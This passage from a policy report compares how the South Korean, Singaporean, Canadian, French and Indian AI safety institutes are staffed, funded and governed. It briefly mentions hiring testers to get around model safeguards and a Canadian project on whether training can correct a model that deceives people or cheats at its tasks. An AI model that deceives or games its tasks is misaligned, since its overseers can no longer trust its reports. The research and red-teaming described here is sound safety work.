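안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills in parliament between 22 June and 3 August 2026. They dealt with AI agents, training data, labels on AI-generated content, workers and children, among other things. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. None of the bills in that account would change the institute's status, but someone would have to assess the designated models, and the institute is the obvious candidate. If it took on that work without more staff, its six evaluators would have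 legal duties on top of their present work.

### A professor of security as director

Kim became director on 12 November 2024, about two weeks before the opening. He came from the department of information security at Seoul Women's University, and his three-year term ends on 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. ETRI's president had earlier named an AI executive from the internet company Naver as a candidate, according to the same newspaper's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*.

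Kim has worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years. He has led a university research centre on AI security and ethics since 2019, and he helped draft the AI Basic Act. He also wrote a declaration of AI ethics that the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* page calls the country's first. The page lists several other current posts, including president of an international association for AI ethics and vice-chair of the Korea Copyright Commission.

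This background suits someone who has to negotiate with ministries, speak to the press and represent South Korea abroad. It is less obviously suited to directing experiments on frontier models, though a director with good technical staff may not need to do that personally. His outside posts are closer to ordinary academic duties than to Akiko Murakami's executive job at an insurance company, and they create fewer commercial conflicts of interest.

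Information about the people who work under him is harder to find. One of them, Taewhi Lee, leads the institute's work on a framework for AI safety. SCAI's *Taewhi LEE* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists his research interests as large-scale data processing and approximate query processing, which means finding quick, nearly correct answers in databases too big to search completely. He received his doctorate in 2014 and is a principal researcher, so he is an experienced scientist who has moved into a new subject.

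One biography can't represent the whole staff, but this is the sort of career you would expect when an electronics and telecommunications laboratory fills the first posts from its own ranks. The institute is also trying to recruit more widely. It wants people who can test large language models and get around their safeguards, as well as experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare. An engineer who has worked on reactor software knows how to collect evidence that a system is safe enough to switch on, a skill few machine-learning researchers learn.

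### Twenty-four partners and 80 volunteers

On the day the institute opened, 24 companies, universities and research institutes formed a consortium around it. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* lists among the members the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, as well as Seoul National University, Korea University and the science and technology university KAIST. The members signed a memorandum of understanding to develop and try out safety frameworks, study international rules and cooperate on technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Each company and university told the institute what it could contribute.

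The consortium gives a small institute access to people who build and use AI in Korean, but it adds no staff. The members' employees remain at their own organisations and decide how much time to spend on it. A memorandum of this kind is easy to sign. Its value depends on whether, say, Naver lets one of its engineers spend a month on a shared testing method, and the launch agreement contained no public promise of that sort.

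The consortium also raises a question of impartiality. Kim has said repeatedly that the institute exists to support Korean companies and is not a regulator. In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), he repeated that it cannot approve or stop a product, and he listed its evaluations so far. They covered the models in a government project to develop Korean foundation models (general-purpose models on which others can build), and AI systems that Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use. Kakao is therefore both a partner of the institute and a company whose AI it has evaluated.

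That is tolerable as long as the evaluation helps Kakao fix problems before launch, but it would be much less so if the public relied on the result. ETRI also has commercial interests of its own, since it develops AI and earned ₩101.2 billion from technology royalties in the three years before the institute opened. A company that the institute evaluates could also be paying ETRI for a licence. The institute could address most of this by disclosing the company's ties to the consortium and to ETRI in each evaluation.

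Kim wants the institute to share the testing with companies that specialise in particular fields, and to help those companies reach an international standard. He reasons that testing whether an AI system helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different knowledge from testing whether it makes teenagers addicted. This is sensible for an institute with six evaluators, but South Korea would first need such companies, and they would need trained staff. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the company Think for BL, complained in September 2026 that the country has training programmes for AI, semiconductors and security but none with a full curriculum for AI reliability. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in saying this, but the shortage is plausible.

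The institute is also taking on more work. It plans to open a website, as early as the start of 2027, where the public can report harm from AI. On 12 November 2026 the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous behaviour. There are more than 13 volunteers for each technical evaluator, and institute staff have to check the volunteers' reports. Kim has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies would share and which would need technicians and security staff before researchers.

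### Singapore's second title for an existing centre

Singapore moved even faster, because its institute's staff already worked at the Digital Trust Centre. The centre has a S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation, which funds research for the government, and from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency for the digital economy and media. The grant began on 1 October 2022, so the centre had spent 19 months on its original task when Singapore designated it as the country's AI safety institute in May 2024.

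That task was "trust technology", meaning tools that let people and companies share data, prove their identity or use a digital service without having to take the other side's honesty for granted. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page divides it into four areas:

- analysing sensitive data while keeping it private
- checking whether digital products and services deserve trust, including whether AI is fair
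- computing securely across several systems
- verifying digital identities and assets

AI safety fits most easily into the second area, where it began as a small part of one item. The centre also had to train 100 researchers in digital trust and help businesses use the new tools. Mastercard, an early partner, set up a joint laboratory with NTU in 2022 for cybersecurity research and training.

The S$50 million grant pays for work on privacy, identity and secure computing as well as AI safety, so it is not the budget of Singapore's AI safety institute alone. The centre gives its starting date but no end date, and no separate amount for AI safety. If the grant were spread over five years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would come to S$10 million a year. If a third of that went to AI safety, the institute would have a little over S$3 million a year, less than South Korea's. If two-thirds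 did, it would have about S$6.7 million, roughly in the same range as South Korea's. The published figures are not enough to tell which is closer.

### IMDA makes policy and the university does research

IMDA is in overall charge of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and the Digital Trust Centre carries out the technical work in partnership with IMDA. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops the basic policy and represents the institute to foreign governments and other AI safety institutes. A foreign official who wants to plan a joint test would therefore talk to IMDA, and researchers at the university might then help design and run the test.

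This is simpler than the Japanese arrangement. Singapore's researchers have one main government partner, which also helps fund them. IMDA's officials know how to negotiate and write policy, so the scientists don't have to learn. But each side may know too little about the other's work. An official may promise a foreign partner a test that the researchers can't finish in time, or the researchers may spend a year on a method that isn't useful for policy.

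IMDA also has strong influence over the centre. Its chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, co-chairs the centre's 15-member steering committee with Luke Ong, a vice-president of NTU. The other members listed on the Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page include officials from the defence ministry and the national cybersecurity agency, a manager from the state investment company Temasek, and people from Salesforce and Google Cloud.

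A steering committee for research on privacy and digital identity has good reasons to include a cloud company such as Google. But Google also owns a frontier lab, so when the centre became an AI safety institute, the seat gave Google a role in governing a body that might test its models. There is no evidence that the committee decides which models to test or sees the results in advance, and the centre could easily confirm this publicly.

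### Thirty names and no staff count

Singapore does not publish a staff count for the institute. The centre lists 30 staff below its directors and affiliated professors but does not say which of them work for the institute. Their research interests give some idea of which ones do.

Seven of the 30 work in fields that clearly match the institute's task. Five of them list AI safety among their interests, one works on attacks against large general-purpose models and the safety of AI agents, and one works on AI security. The same number, seven, list blockchain or decentralised finance. Six others have jobs in administration, partnerships, design or events, and the rest mostly work on privacy, cryptography, cloud systems or other kinds of AI.

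Job titles are a poor guide to what staff do, and a count of research titles would group together people who do very different work. One "research engineer" manages the centre's website and organises its events, while another studies mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network.

Different counts put Singapore's institute at five, seven or 30 people, and all of them leave out the IMDA officials who do its policy and international work. Seven seems the best estimate of the number of researchers at the centre who specialise in AI safety. It is probably a little low for the number who contribute, since a privacy specialist can also help test whether an AI agent leaks personal data. Singapore and South Korea have tested agents for such leaks together.

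Some of the work takes place outside the centre. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page on AI safety lists six research projects, three at NTU, two at A*STAR (the government's research agency) and one at the National University of Singapore. For each it gives the "relevant work to AISI", but some of the links are loose. The page lists a project on verifying computations in the presence of malicious adversaries as work to enhance language models, and one on testing AI for unfair bias as red-teaming. The topics are respectable, but the centre seems to have taken projects in trust technology and looked for a heading that would make them fit the new institute.

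The executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, shows the same continuity. He directs the Digital Trust Centre, the AI Safety Institute and a research centre for privacy technology, and is also an associate vice-president of NTU and a professor of computer science. He earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1990, taught in London, Singapore and Beijing, and founded an electronic security company in 1997. The co-director, Wang Huaxiong, is a mathematician and the deputy director of the privacy centre. Lam knows digital security and the Singaporean government well, but he has at least five jobs and can give the institute only part of his week.

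### A quick start with the host's people and priorities

Speed is the clearest benefit of using a host. South Korea opened a working office six months after announcing its institute, and Singapore needed little more than a decision to set one up. Both could join the International Network at its founding in November 2024 and take part in its joint tests. A stand-alone agency would probably have needed a new law, a building and a year of recruitment before it had anything to offer other countries.

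The two institutes differ in how well they can keep staff. An ETRI researcher can stay at the Korean institute for many years, whereas Japan planned to replace its borrowed officials every year or two. The Korean institute has also kept the same director through a change of ETRI president. University centres are less stable, because their research fellows and engineers often have short contracts that depend on a grant. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre may therefore lose most of its current staff, along with their experience of testing AI. A firm commitment to fund AI safety after the present grant would do more to keep them than the title of national institute.

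The host's priorities can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety. On 30 September 2026, ETRI's new president, Park Se-woong, announced a major change of direction after four months in office. According to 송 (2026), in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*, he wants ETRI to depend less on government-commissioned research and to concentrate on what the country needs, with AI and digital technology at the centre. The institute could benefit, since testing dangerous AI is easy to describe as a national need. But so is building a strong Korean model, and the ministry's budget leaves little doubt that the government considers the model more urgent.

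The staff's training in other fields matters more for some tests than for others. Security researchers, whom both directors know well from their own careers, are well suited to testing whether a model can hack into a network. Kim said in 2025 that the institutes were paying more attention to malicious uses of AI and less to hypothetical threats. People who have worked on large databases can organise the thousands of trial runs that a serious evaluation needs. Biology is a bigger gap, because neither a telecommunications laboratory nor a centre for digital trust would normally employ anyone who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. NTU has other departments that could help, and the Korean institute could ask a consortium university, but someone has to arrange it.

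Retraining takes time, but AI safety is so young that almost everyone in it came from another field, and a good cryptographer may become a useful evaluator within a year. The more serious danger is that researchers continue their old work under a new description, which seems to have happened with some of Singapore's projects. South Korea's arrangement protects better against this because a new unit has its own divisions and no older mission to continue.

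Lee Jeong-heon's proposal to make the Korean institute independent would solve some of these problems and create others. An independent institute could set its own salaries, within any government limits, and hire a virologist without asking ETRI. It would also have to run its own payroll, procurement and computer security, which could easily occupy several of its 20 or 30 people. Japan wanted three officials for such tasks even though IPA already provides a good deal of administration. Nor would independence by itself give the institute access to AI companies. The institute was still part of ETRI when it signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*).

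A cheaper reform would be to keep the institute at ETRI but give it a protected budget and let its director decide whom to hire and at what salary. ETRI would still supply the accountants, the building and, occasionally, a database expert. This would achieve much of what the lawmaker wants, and the institute could start recruiting under the new rules before Kim's term ends in November 2027.

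## Professors paid through research grants: Canada

Canada committed more than half of its AI safety institute's first budget to a research programme run as a grant-funded network. The government pays for research projects, and the researchers stay with their own employers instead of joining the institute. Most of them are university professors and the younger researchers in their groups.

### How a grant differs from a job

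A funder issues a call for proposals, announcing that money is available for research on a broad subject. A professor thinks of a question that fits the call and applies, and a committee chooses among the applications. If it picks hers, she spends much of the money on younger researchers who work on the question with her. The university normally continues to pay her salary.

The funder can hold a professor to the project she proposed, but it can't assign her a different one. Suppose a frontier lab offers Canada's institute two weeks with an unreleased model, starting on Monday. The head of a testing team would assign three engineers and postpone their other work. An official with only grants to offer would have to ask professors for help. Some might agree because an unreleased model is interesting, but others would have exams to mark, and all could refuse. Even Japan's company secondees are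 closer to ordinary employees, since they work in the institute's own teams during their secondment.

### A policy office, a laboratory and a grant programme

The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), leads the institute. It set out the division of work in a *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing paper for the minister to use in parliament:

- An office inside ISED coordinates policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes.
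- The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses.
- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that also runs much of the national AI strategy, pays for projects that researchers propose themselves.

The NRC is the closest thing the government has to its own testers, because its scientists are public employees and its projects follow the government's priorities. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects through the NRC, according to ISED's updated *Question Period Note* (2025). They included work on deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. Only some of this is the kind of testing the UK institute does, and ISED did not say how many people work on it.

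CIFAR has more freedom. ISED funds it under a contribution agreement, a contract that provides public money for an agreed purpose, and CIFAR decides which researchers receive the money. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, still thought it critical for the government to lead the institute as a whole. She told BetaKit, in *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, that the work needs policy and diplomatic expertise, which professors don't usually have.

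### An office without a published head or headcount

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website gives a shared email address but no director's name or staff number. ISED's 2024 and 2025 notes for ministers also omit both. It is easier to find out who awards the grants. Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister at ISED, described the institute to a Senate committee in February 2026 (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026), but he appeared as the department's witness on AI in general. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all name their institutes' directors.

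The budget gives a rough upper limit on staff numbers. The government set aside C$50 million over five years in April 2024, and C$27 million of this went to CIFAR, as Brooks reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). That left C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the ISED office and the NRC together. If they spent all of it on staff, it would pay for about 30 people, assuming each costs C$150,000 a year with overheads. The actual number funded this way is probably much lower, since research projects also need equipment and computing, though either body could add staff from its other funds.

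### From C$50 million to C$2.4 million

CIFAR's share is C$27 million, an average of C$5.4 million a year. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. This was 9% of its share.

That year CIFAR offered Catalyst Grants for short, risky projects and Solution Networks for groups working together on a longer-term problem. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), Catalyst Grants were worth C$100,000 for up to a year, and Solution Networks were worth up to C$700,000 over two or three years. In February 2026 CIFAR added awards under the Alignment Project, a group of funders led by the UK institute.

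| Award | Money for each project | Length | Projects | Call opened | Winners announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grant | C$100,000 | One year | 10 | 30 January 2025 | 4 June 2025 |
| Solution Network | Up to C$700,000 | Two or three years | 2 | 4 March 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Alignment Project | C$165,000 a year | One year, perhaps two | 4 | 5 August 2025 | 19 February 2026 |

Ten Catalyst Grants and two networks funded at the maximum add up to exactly C$2.4 million. If CIFAR reached its total this way, C$1.4 million of it is for work that will run until late 2027 or 2028, and the researchers spent far less than C$2.4 million in 2025.

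CIFAR also counted more than 55 experts in the programme. Divided among 55 people, C$2.4 million is about C$44,000 each, some of it spread over several years. Few of them can be working on these projects full-time, so the 55 are not comparable to the UK institute's 100 technical staff.

The people most likely to work full-time are postdoctoral researchers, who have finished a doctorate but don't yet have a permanent post. CIFAR said each Catalyst Grant would support up to two of them, so the ten grants could support up to 20. A project with two could pay each at most C$50,000, and paying that much would leave nothing for computing. Nicolas Papernot, one of the programme's two directors, said in early 2025 that even the government's separate C$2 billion plan for computing was "really just keeping us afloat".

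### Staff scientists in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal

CIFAR also uses part of the C$27 million to subsidise Canada's three national AI institutes so that they can hire staff scientists to study safety, as Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). The institutes are Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montreal. These positions are closer to ordinary employment than research grants are.

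Amii, the clearest example, had a five-person team by January 2026: a leader, two applied research scientists, a machine-learning engineer and a postdoctoral fellow (Lefaivre Škopac 2026, *Amii Trust & Safety*). The team looks for weaknesses in frontier models and studies how to design and test new safeguards. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, who directs this work, described 2025 as a year of building the team and 2026 as the start of carrying out its research. She did not say how much of the team's cost the subsidy covers.

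Staff scientists are more useful in an emergency than professors with grants because a manager can reassign them at short notice. But that manager works for Amii, so the government would still have to ask Amii to do it. If Vector and Mila each had a team as large as Amii's, Canada would have 15 such scientists. They might be the best available reserve of testers for Canada's institute, if it arranged in advance to use them.

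### The people who choose the projects

Papernot and Catherine Régis have led the research programme together since December 2024. Papernot is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on health care, human rights and the regulation of AI. Both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, funded research posts at the three national institutes. Some chair holders have also worked for AI companies, which makes it harder to count lab alumni.

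The directors chair a research council that planned to meet monthly to set priorities and decide on funding, as Brooks explained in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). The nine other members all have jobs elsewhere. They include Joel Martin, the NRC's chief science officer, and Strome from CIFAR. Kira Lussier, a CIFAR programme manager, manages the council, the calls and the application reviews, according to CIFAR's *Kira Lussier*, so at least one person's main job is to run the programme.

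*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists 11 council members, eight of whom belong to Amii, Mila or Vector. Researchers at the same three institutes also receive much of the money. For example, researchers affiliated with Amii led three Catalyst projects and two of the four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Canada has a few large AI centres, and it would be hard to find enough qualified judges with no ties to them. CIFAR presumably asks members to leave the room when their own institute's applications come up, and it could easily publish who withdrew from each decision.

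A second group of advisers, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, works directly with the government and advises on the institute's research priorities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Deval Pandya of the Vector Institute is on both this group and the research council, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* page. Both bodies can influence which subjects the institute studies, but neither supplies it with staff.

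### Sixteen months for one small project

CIPHER's researchers are building an AI system to help civil society organisations find and counter coordinated disinformation campaigns, with people checking the system's work. CIPHER seems to be one of the ten Catalyst projects, since some of them deal with misinformation and neither of the two Solution Networks does.

CIFAR opened the Catalyst call on 30 January 2025, 11 weeks after the government launched the institute. Researchers had until 27 February to apply, and CIFAR announced the winners 14 weeks later, in early June. On 21 January 2026, CIFAR described CIPHER as still in development. If the year of funding began with the announcement, it ended in early June 2026, 16 months after the call opened.

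This is quick compared with many academic grants, and CIFAR fairly describes the programme as suitable for "rapidly deployed projects". The Solution Networks took over eight months from call to launch, and their results will come much later. But frontier labs can replace their models several times in 16 months, so a report on whether a particular model is dangerous could easily be out of date when the project ends, though a method for finding disinformation may still be useful.

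The subjects also reflect who proposes them. One Solution Network studies AI-generated content in the justice system, where judges need help with fabricated evidence. The other studies how AI models treat dialects and linguistic minorities. A model that understands one kind of French better than another will serve some Canadians badly. Neither network will tell the government whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. Papernot and Régis had decided to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and privacy, and leave longer-term existential risks for later.

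Some of the work the programme supports is closer to what other institutes do. Researchers at Vector assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and Mila's AI Safety Studio develops protections for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots. A national AI institute that employs engineers is better placed to do such work than a professor with two postdoctoral researchers and one year of funding.

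### Four projects for the Alignment Project

Canada's institute and the UK institute signed a C$1 million partnership in July 2025 to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The four Canadian projects also get specialised computing and expert support (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). This fills a gap in the Catalyst Grants.

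Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta leads the project with the most direct use in testing, which aims to measure failures so rare that an ordinary test would miss them. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but with millions of users it would happen regularly. Statisticians already have tools for estimating the probability of rare events, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models. A good method would help every institute that tests models, including those with far more staff than Canada's.

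Her colleague Linglong Kong asks whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to deceive people or cheat at its tasks. Zhijing Jin, in Toronto, uses game theory to look for provable limits on what several AI agents can do when they work together. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, generates artificial physics data with known rules so researchers can check whether a model has learned those rules or only the surface patterns. All four projects could produce valuable science, though Kahn's is the furthest from anything a government could use next year.

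The first year costs C$660,000. A second year for all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada has committed, so some projects will stop after a year unless someone provides more money.

### More money in 2026, and no clear change in structure

The government published a new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. According to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), the government promised a further C$50 million for the institute and about 70 more AI chairs for CIFAR. The chairs cover AI research in general, and only some of the new chairholders are likely to work on safety.

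The new money doubles the total committed to the institute, to C$100 million. In its *Question Period Note* of June 2026, ISED said the institute would use the money to follow new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparency evaluations of AI models". ISED did not say how many years the money would cover or how it would be divided among the office, the NRC and CIFAR. A transparency evaluation might mean checking what a developer discloses about its model, which needs far fewer engineers than searching for dangerous abilities. The institute's first blog post, a month later, was about what information evaluators should share, which fits that reading but is far from confirming it.

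In September the government announced that it is putting C$150 million into Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). That is one and a half times everything it has promised the institute. Bengio may well achieve more with it than a government office would, but his researchers won't be on call for ISED either. He also leads the group that advises the institute on its research, so the government should probably keep his advice on priorities separate from decisions about funding his own work.

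On 13 October Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security. According to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and described the partnership as combining Canadian research strengths with British expertise in testing. A Canadian scientist who spent a year with the UK's testers could bring back skills that are hard to learn from papers, but this would help the government only if she had a job in Ottawa to return to.

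### Lasting expertise, but few testers

The grant model's main advantage is that researchers can stay in the field for decades. Since 2017 the national AI strategy has supported more than 120 AI chairs, over 50 of whom came from abroad, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025). The three institutes report about 250 internships a year by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. If a tenth of these chairs and interns took up safety, Canada would have more safety specialists than most of the six safety institutes have staff.

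Papernot argued that even AI developers understand little about how general-purpose models work, and that regulators will have better access to expertise if more researchers study the subject. Régis added that the gap between companies and everyone else would keep growing without independent public research. Professors can also publish results that embarrass a company or a minister without either's permission. These are strong reasons to fund professors. A government that hired 20 testers but neglected universities would soon struggle to replace testers who left.

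CIFAR's Catalyst Grants are too short to guarantee a lasting research community. A professor will probably still be at her university in ten years, but the postdoctoral researchers on a grant have funding for only one year. They do much of the daily work and learn the new methods, and a frontier lab can offer them far better pay. Longer fellowships would probably help CIFAR build a lasting community more than another round of small projects would.

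University expertise is also less useful when the government needs a quick, confidential answer. The programme generally makes its work public and open source, which helps science but complicates pre-release testing, where a developer may demand secrecy. When the institute opened in November 2024, its tasks already included testing models, but a senior official said the government had not decided whether to assess them before release. ISED has since cited a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as an example of cooperation on safety research and testing. Even if a company agrees to share a model, the institute still needs people who are free to examine it.

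Canada could draw testers from the NRC. The NRC would need a team that works on frontier models full time, with secure computers and permission to drop a deepfake study when something urgent arrives. Fifteen people at an assumed C$250,000 a year each, including computing, would cost C$3.75 million a year, or just under C$19 million over five years, which is less than two-fifths of the new C$50 million. The institute could use some of the rest to pay Amii, Mila and Vector a yearly fee for a fixed number of days of their staff scientists' time, available at short notice under confidentiality agreements signed beforehand.

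## Partner organisations around a small centre: France and India

Canada mostly pays individual researchers for specific projects, whereas France and India work with whole organisations. Both have a network institute, a group of organisations that work together under one name but keep their own staff, budgets and leaders. India's also has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office sets the agenda and partner organisations do the work.

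France and India both announced their institutes in the last days of January 2025. France linked four established public bodies that already had ties to one another. India invited universities, companies and public agencies to set up new units, so it had to build the parts of its network as well as connect them.

### An institute that can't sign a contract

France launched INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, on 31 January 2025. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at the computer science institute Inria, explained in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025) that INESIA has no legal personality. It therefore can't employ anyone, sign contracts or own servers. Everyone who works for it is employed by another organisation.

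Two government offices steer France's institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the prime minister's office (Indiplomacy, 2025). The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry and promotes French business. There are good reasons to involve both, since an AI model can be both a security risk and an export. But the two offices could easily want different things if a test went badly for a French developer such as Mistral.

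Four members do the technical work:

| Member | Main work | What it can add to a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The state's cybersecurity agency | Finding out whether a model helps hackers, and whether hackers can break into the system around it |
| Inria | Public research in computer science | New test methods, and scientists who study how models work |
| LNE | The national laboratory for measurement and product testing | Test data, repeatable procedures and estimates of error |
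| PEReN | Technical expertise for the regulation of digital services | Tools for examining a company's algorithms from the outside |

These bodies had cooperated long before INESIA existed. Inria had agreements with each of the other three, and Le Voyer said they had worked on AI evaluation for more than a year before the launch. PEReN also works with RegalIA, a project Inria started in 2020 to find out how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The RegalIA researchers have to infer what an algorithm does from its behaviour, much as anyone testing a model without the developer's help does.

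INESIA has three missions, according to LNE (2025): evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Only the second closely resembles the British institute's work. Le Voyer called this a major difference from other countries' institutes. INESIA was to provide measurements and test procedures for the whole range of systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, and he pointed in particular to Articles 8 to 15.

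Those articles set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are in another part of the Act, and the European Commission enforces them. A French engineer could therefore spend years testing recruitment software and no frontier models, and still be doing the work the government set up INESIA to do.

### Fifteen people at LNE

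LNE is the clearest example of what a member contributes. Its AI evaluation department has about fifteen engineers and PhDs. LNE has worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotics systems.

A laboratory of this kind starts by deciding what a good result would be. Suppose an ambulance service wants to buy software that transcribes emergency calls. The engineers collect recordings of callers with different accents, some with traffic or shouting in the background. They compare the software's transcripts with careful human ones and count the words it gets wrong. They also check how much the error rate changes with a different set of recordings. The service might then learn, before buying, that the software gets 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 30% beside a motorway.

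The 1,500 evaluations come to about 100 a year. With fifteen people, that would be six or seven per person each year, or roughly eight weeks' work per evaluation. The department was probably smaller in its early years, which would make the average even shorter. Many of these evaluations must have been fairly small or have reused earlier test data. They are good evidence of experience, but not equivalent to 1,500 examinations of frontier models.

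It is harder to test whether a chatbot can help someone hack into a hospital, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check its output against. The result also depends partly on the tester, since someone who gives up after a day may conclude that the model is harmless when a better hacker might get it to help within a week. LNE's engineers would need ANSSI's people to do the hacking, but they could still improve the test by deciding how many attempts to make, keeping the conditions the same for each model and calculating how uncertain the result is.

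LNE also has customers, and the page describing its role in INESIA advertised its services and facilities for meeting the requirements of the AI Act. The same laboratory can therefore help the state decide how to measure compliance and then sell measurements to the companies that have to comply. Testing laboratories have long had this problem and usually manage it by separating the people who advise from the people who test, which is awkward with about fifteen people.

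SGDSN and DGE do not seem to have published a headcount for INESIA or its coordinators. If each of the four members assigned a team the size of LNE's, INESIA would have about 60 people, the number Japan wants to reach by March 2027. If each assigned five people, it would have 20. Both figures are only illustrations, and the actual number would change from month to month because members can reassign their staff at any time.

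### New research money and an agency in demand

Le Voyer said at the launch that one of INESIA's missions was to set up a research programme led by Inria and involve the whole French scientific community. In September 2026, almost 20 months later, Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that the money comes from France 2030, the government's investment plan, which also supports INESIA. Inria's programme is very likely the one Le Voyer had in mind.

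If a researcher costs €90,000 a year with overheads, €13.5 million would pay for 150 years of work, such as 30 people for five years. That team would be about twice the size of LNE's department. But Inria runs the programme in its role as a national agency for digital research programmes, and much of the work may go to universities and other laboratories. SGDSN could not call on those researchers at short notice any more easily than the Canadian government can call on a professor.

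ANSSI, by contrast, has the right people, but many others want their time. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (August 2026) described the agency as in heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI. ANSSI had invited bids from contractors to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, for a working group called Sepia.

ANSSI still needed to buy outside expertise to check the new method, although its partners in INESIA include a measurement laboratory and a research institute that could have done this. An outside check is sensible before relying on a new method, and ANSSI may have wanted a reviewer with no stake in the result. Its partners may also have been too busy.

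The demand is likely to grow. On 9 November 2026 the Élysée, President Emmanuel Macron's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also want shared technical standards and tools that keep up with the models. France will need people to negotiate the framework and others to try out the tests, and the obvious candidates already work for INESIA's four members.

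### India's call for partners

By December 2024, India's ministry for electronics and IT had consulted industry, universities, civil society and international bodies on the framework, scope and operation of its AI safety institute, according to the ministry's answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha (2024)). The government was already funding projects on subjects such as explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms.

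The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, which also buys computing power and trains students. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) says the mission would "incubate" the institute, while research institutions and private-sector partners joined the hub and took up projects. The mission also announced that more than 18,000 graphics processors were available, which could give the institute access to more computing power than most of its foreign counterparts have.

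On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners. It set a deadline of 9 June and later extended it by a month. Each partner must set up a dedicated IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, and the cells together serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity". The institute divides the work among the partners according to their expertise and the subjects they proposed in their applications. It can change a partner's tasks as AI develops.

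An Indian university with a cell agrees to maintain a unit that takes work from the hub. One month the cell might build a set of test questions in Tamil, and the next it might check whether a model gives bad medical advice to people who mix Hindi and English. If the arrangement works as IndiaAI described it, the hub will have more control over its partners than Canada's CIFAR has over professors with Catalyst Grants, who each agree to spend a year on a question of their own.

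The money comes as grant-in-aid, which in India means public money that the recipient must spend on an approved purpose and account for. It pays for work under the institute's mandate: Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, guidelines and frameworks, training and awareness programmes, and preparation for the next generation of AI systems. The cell's staff stay on the partner's payroll.

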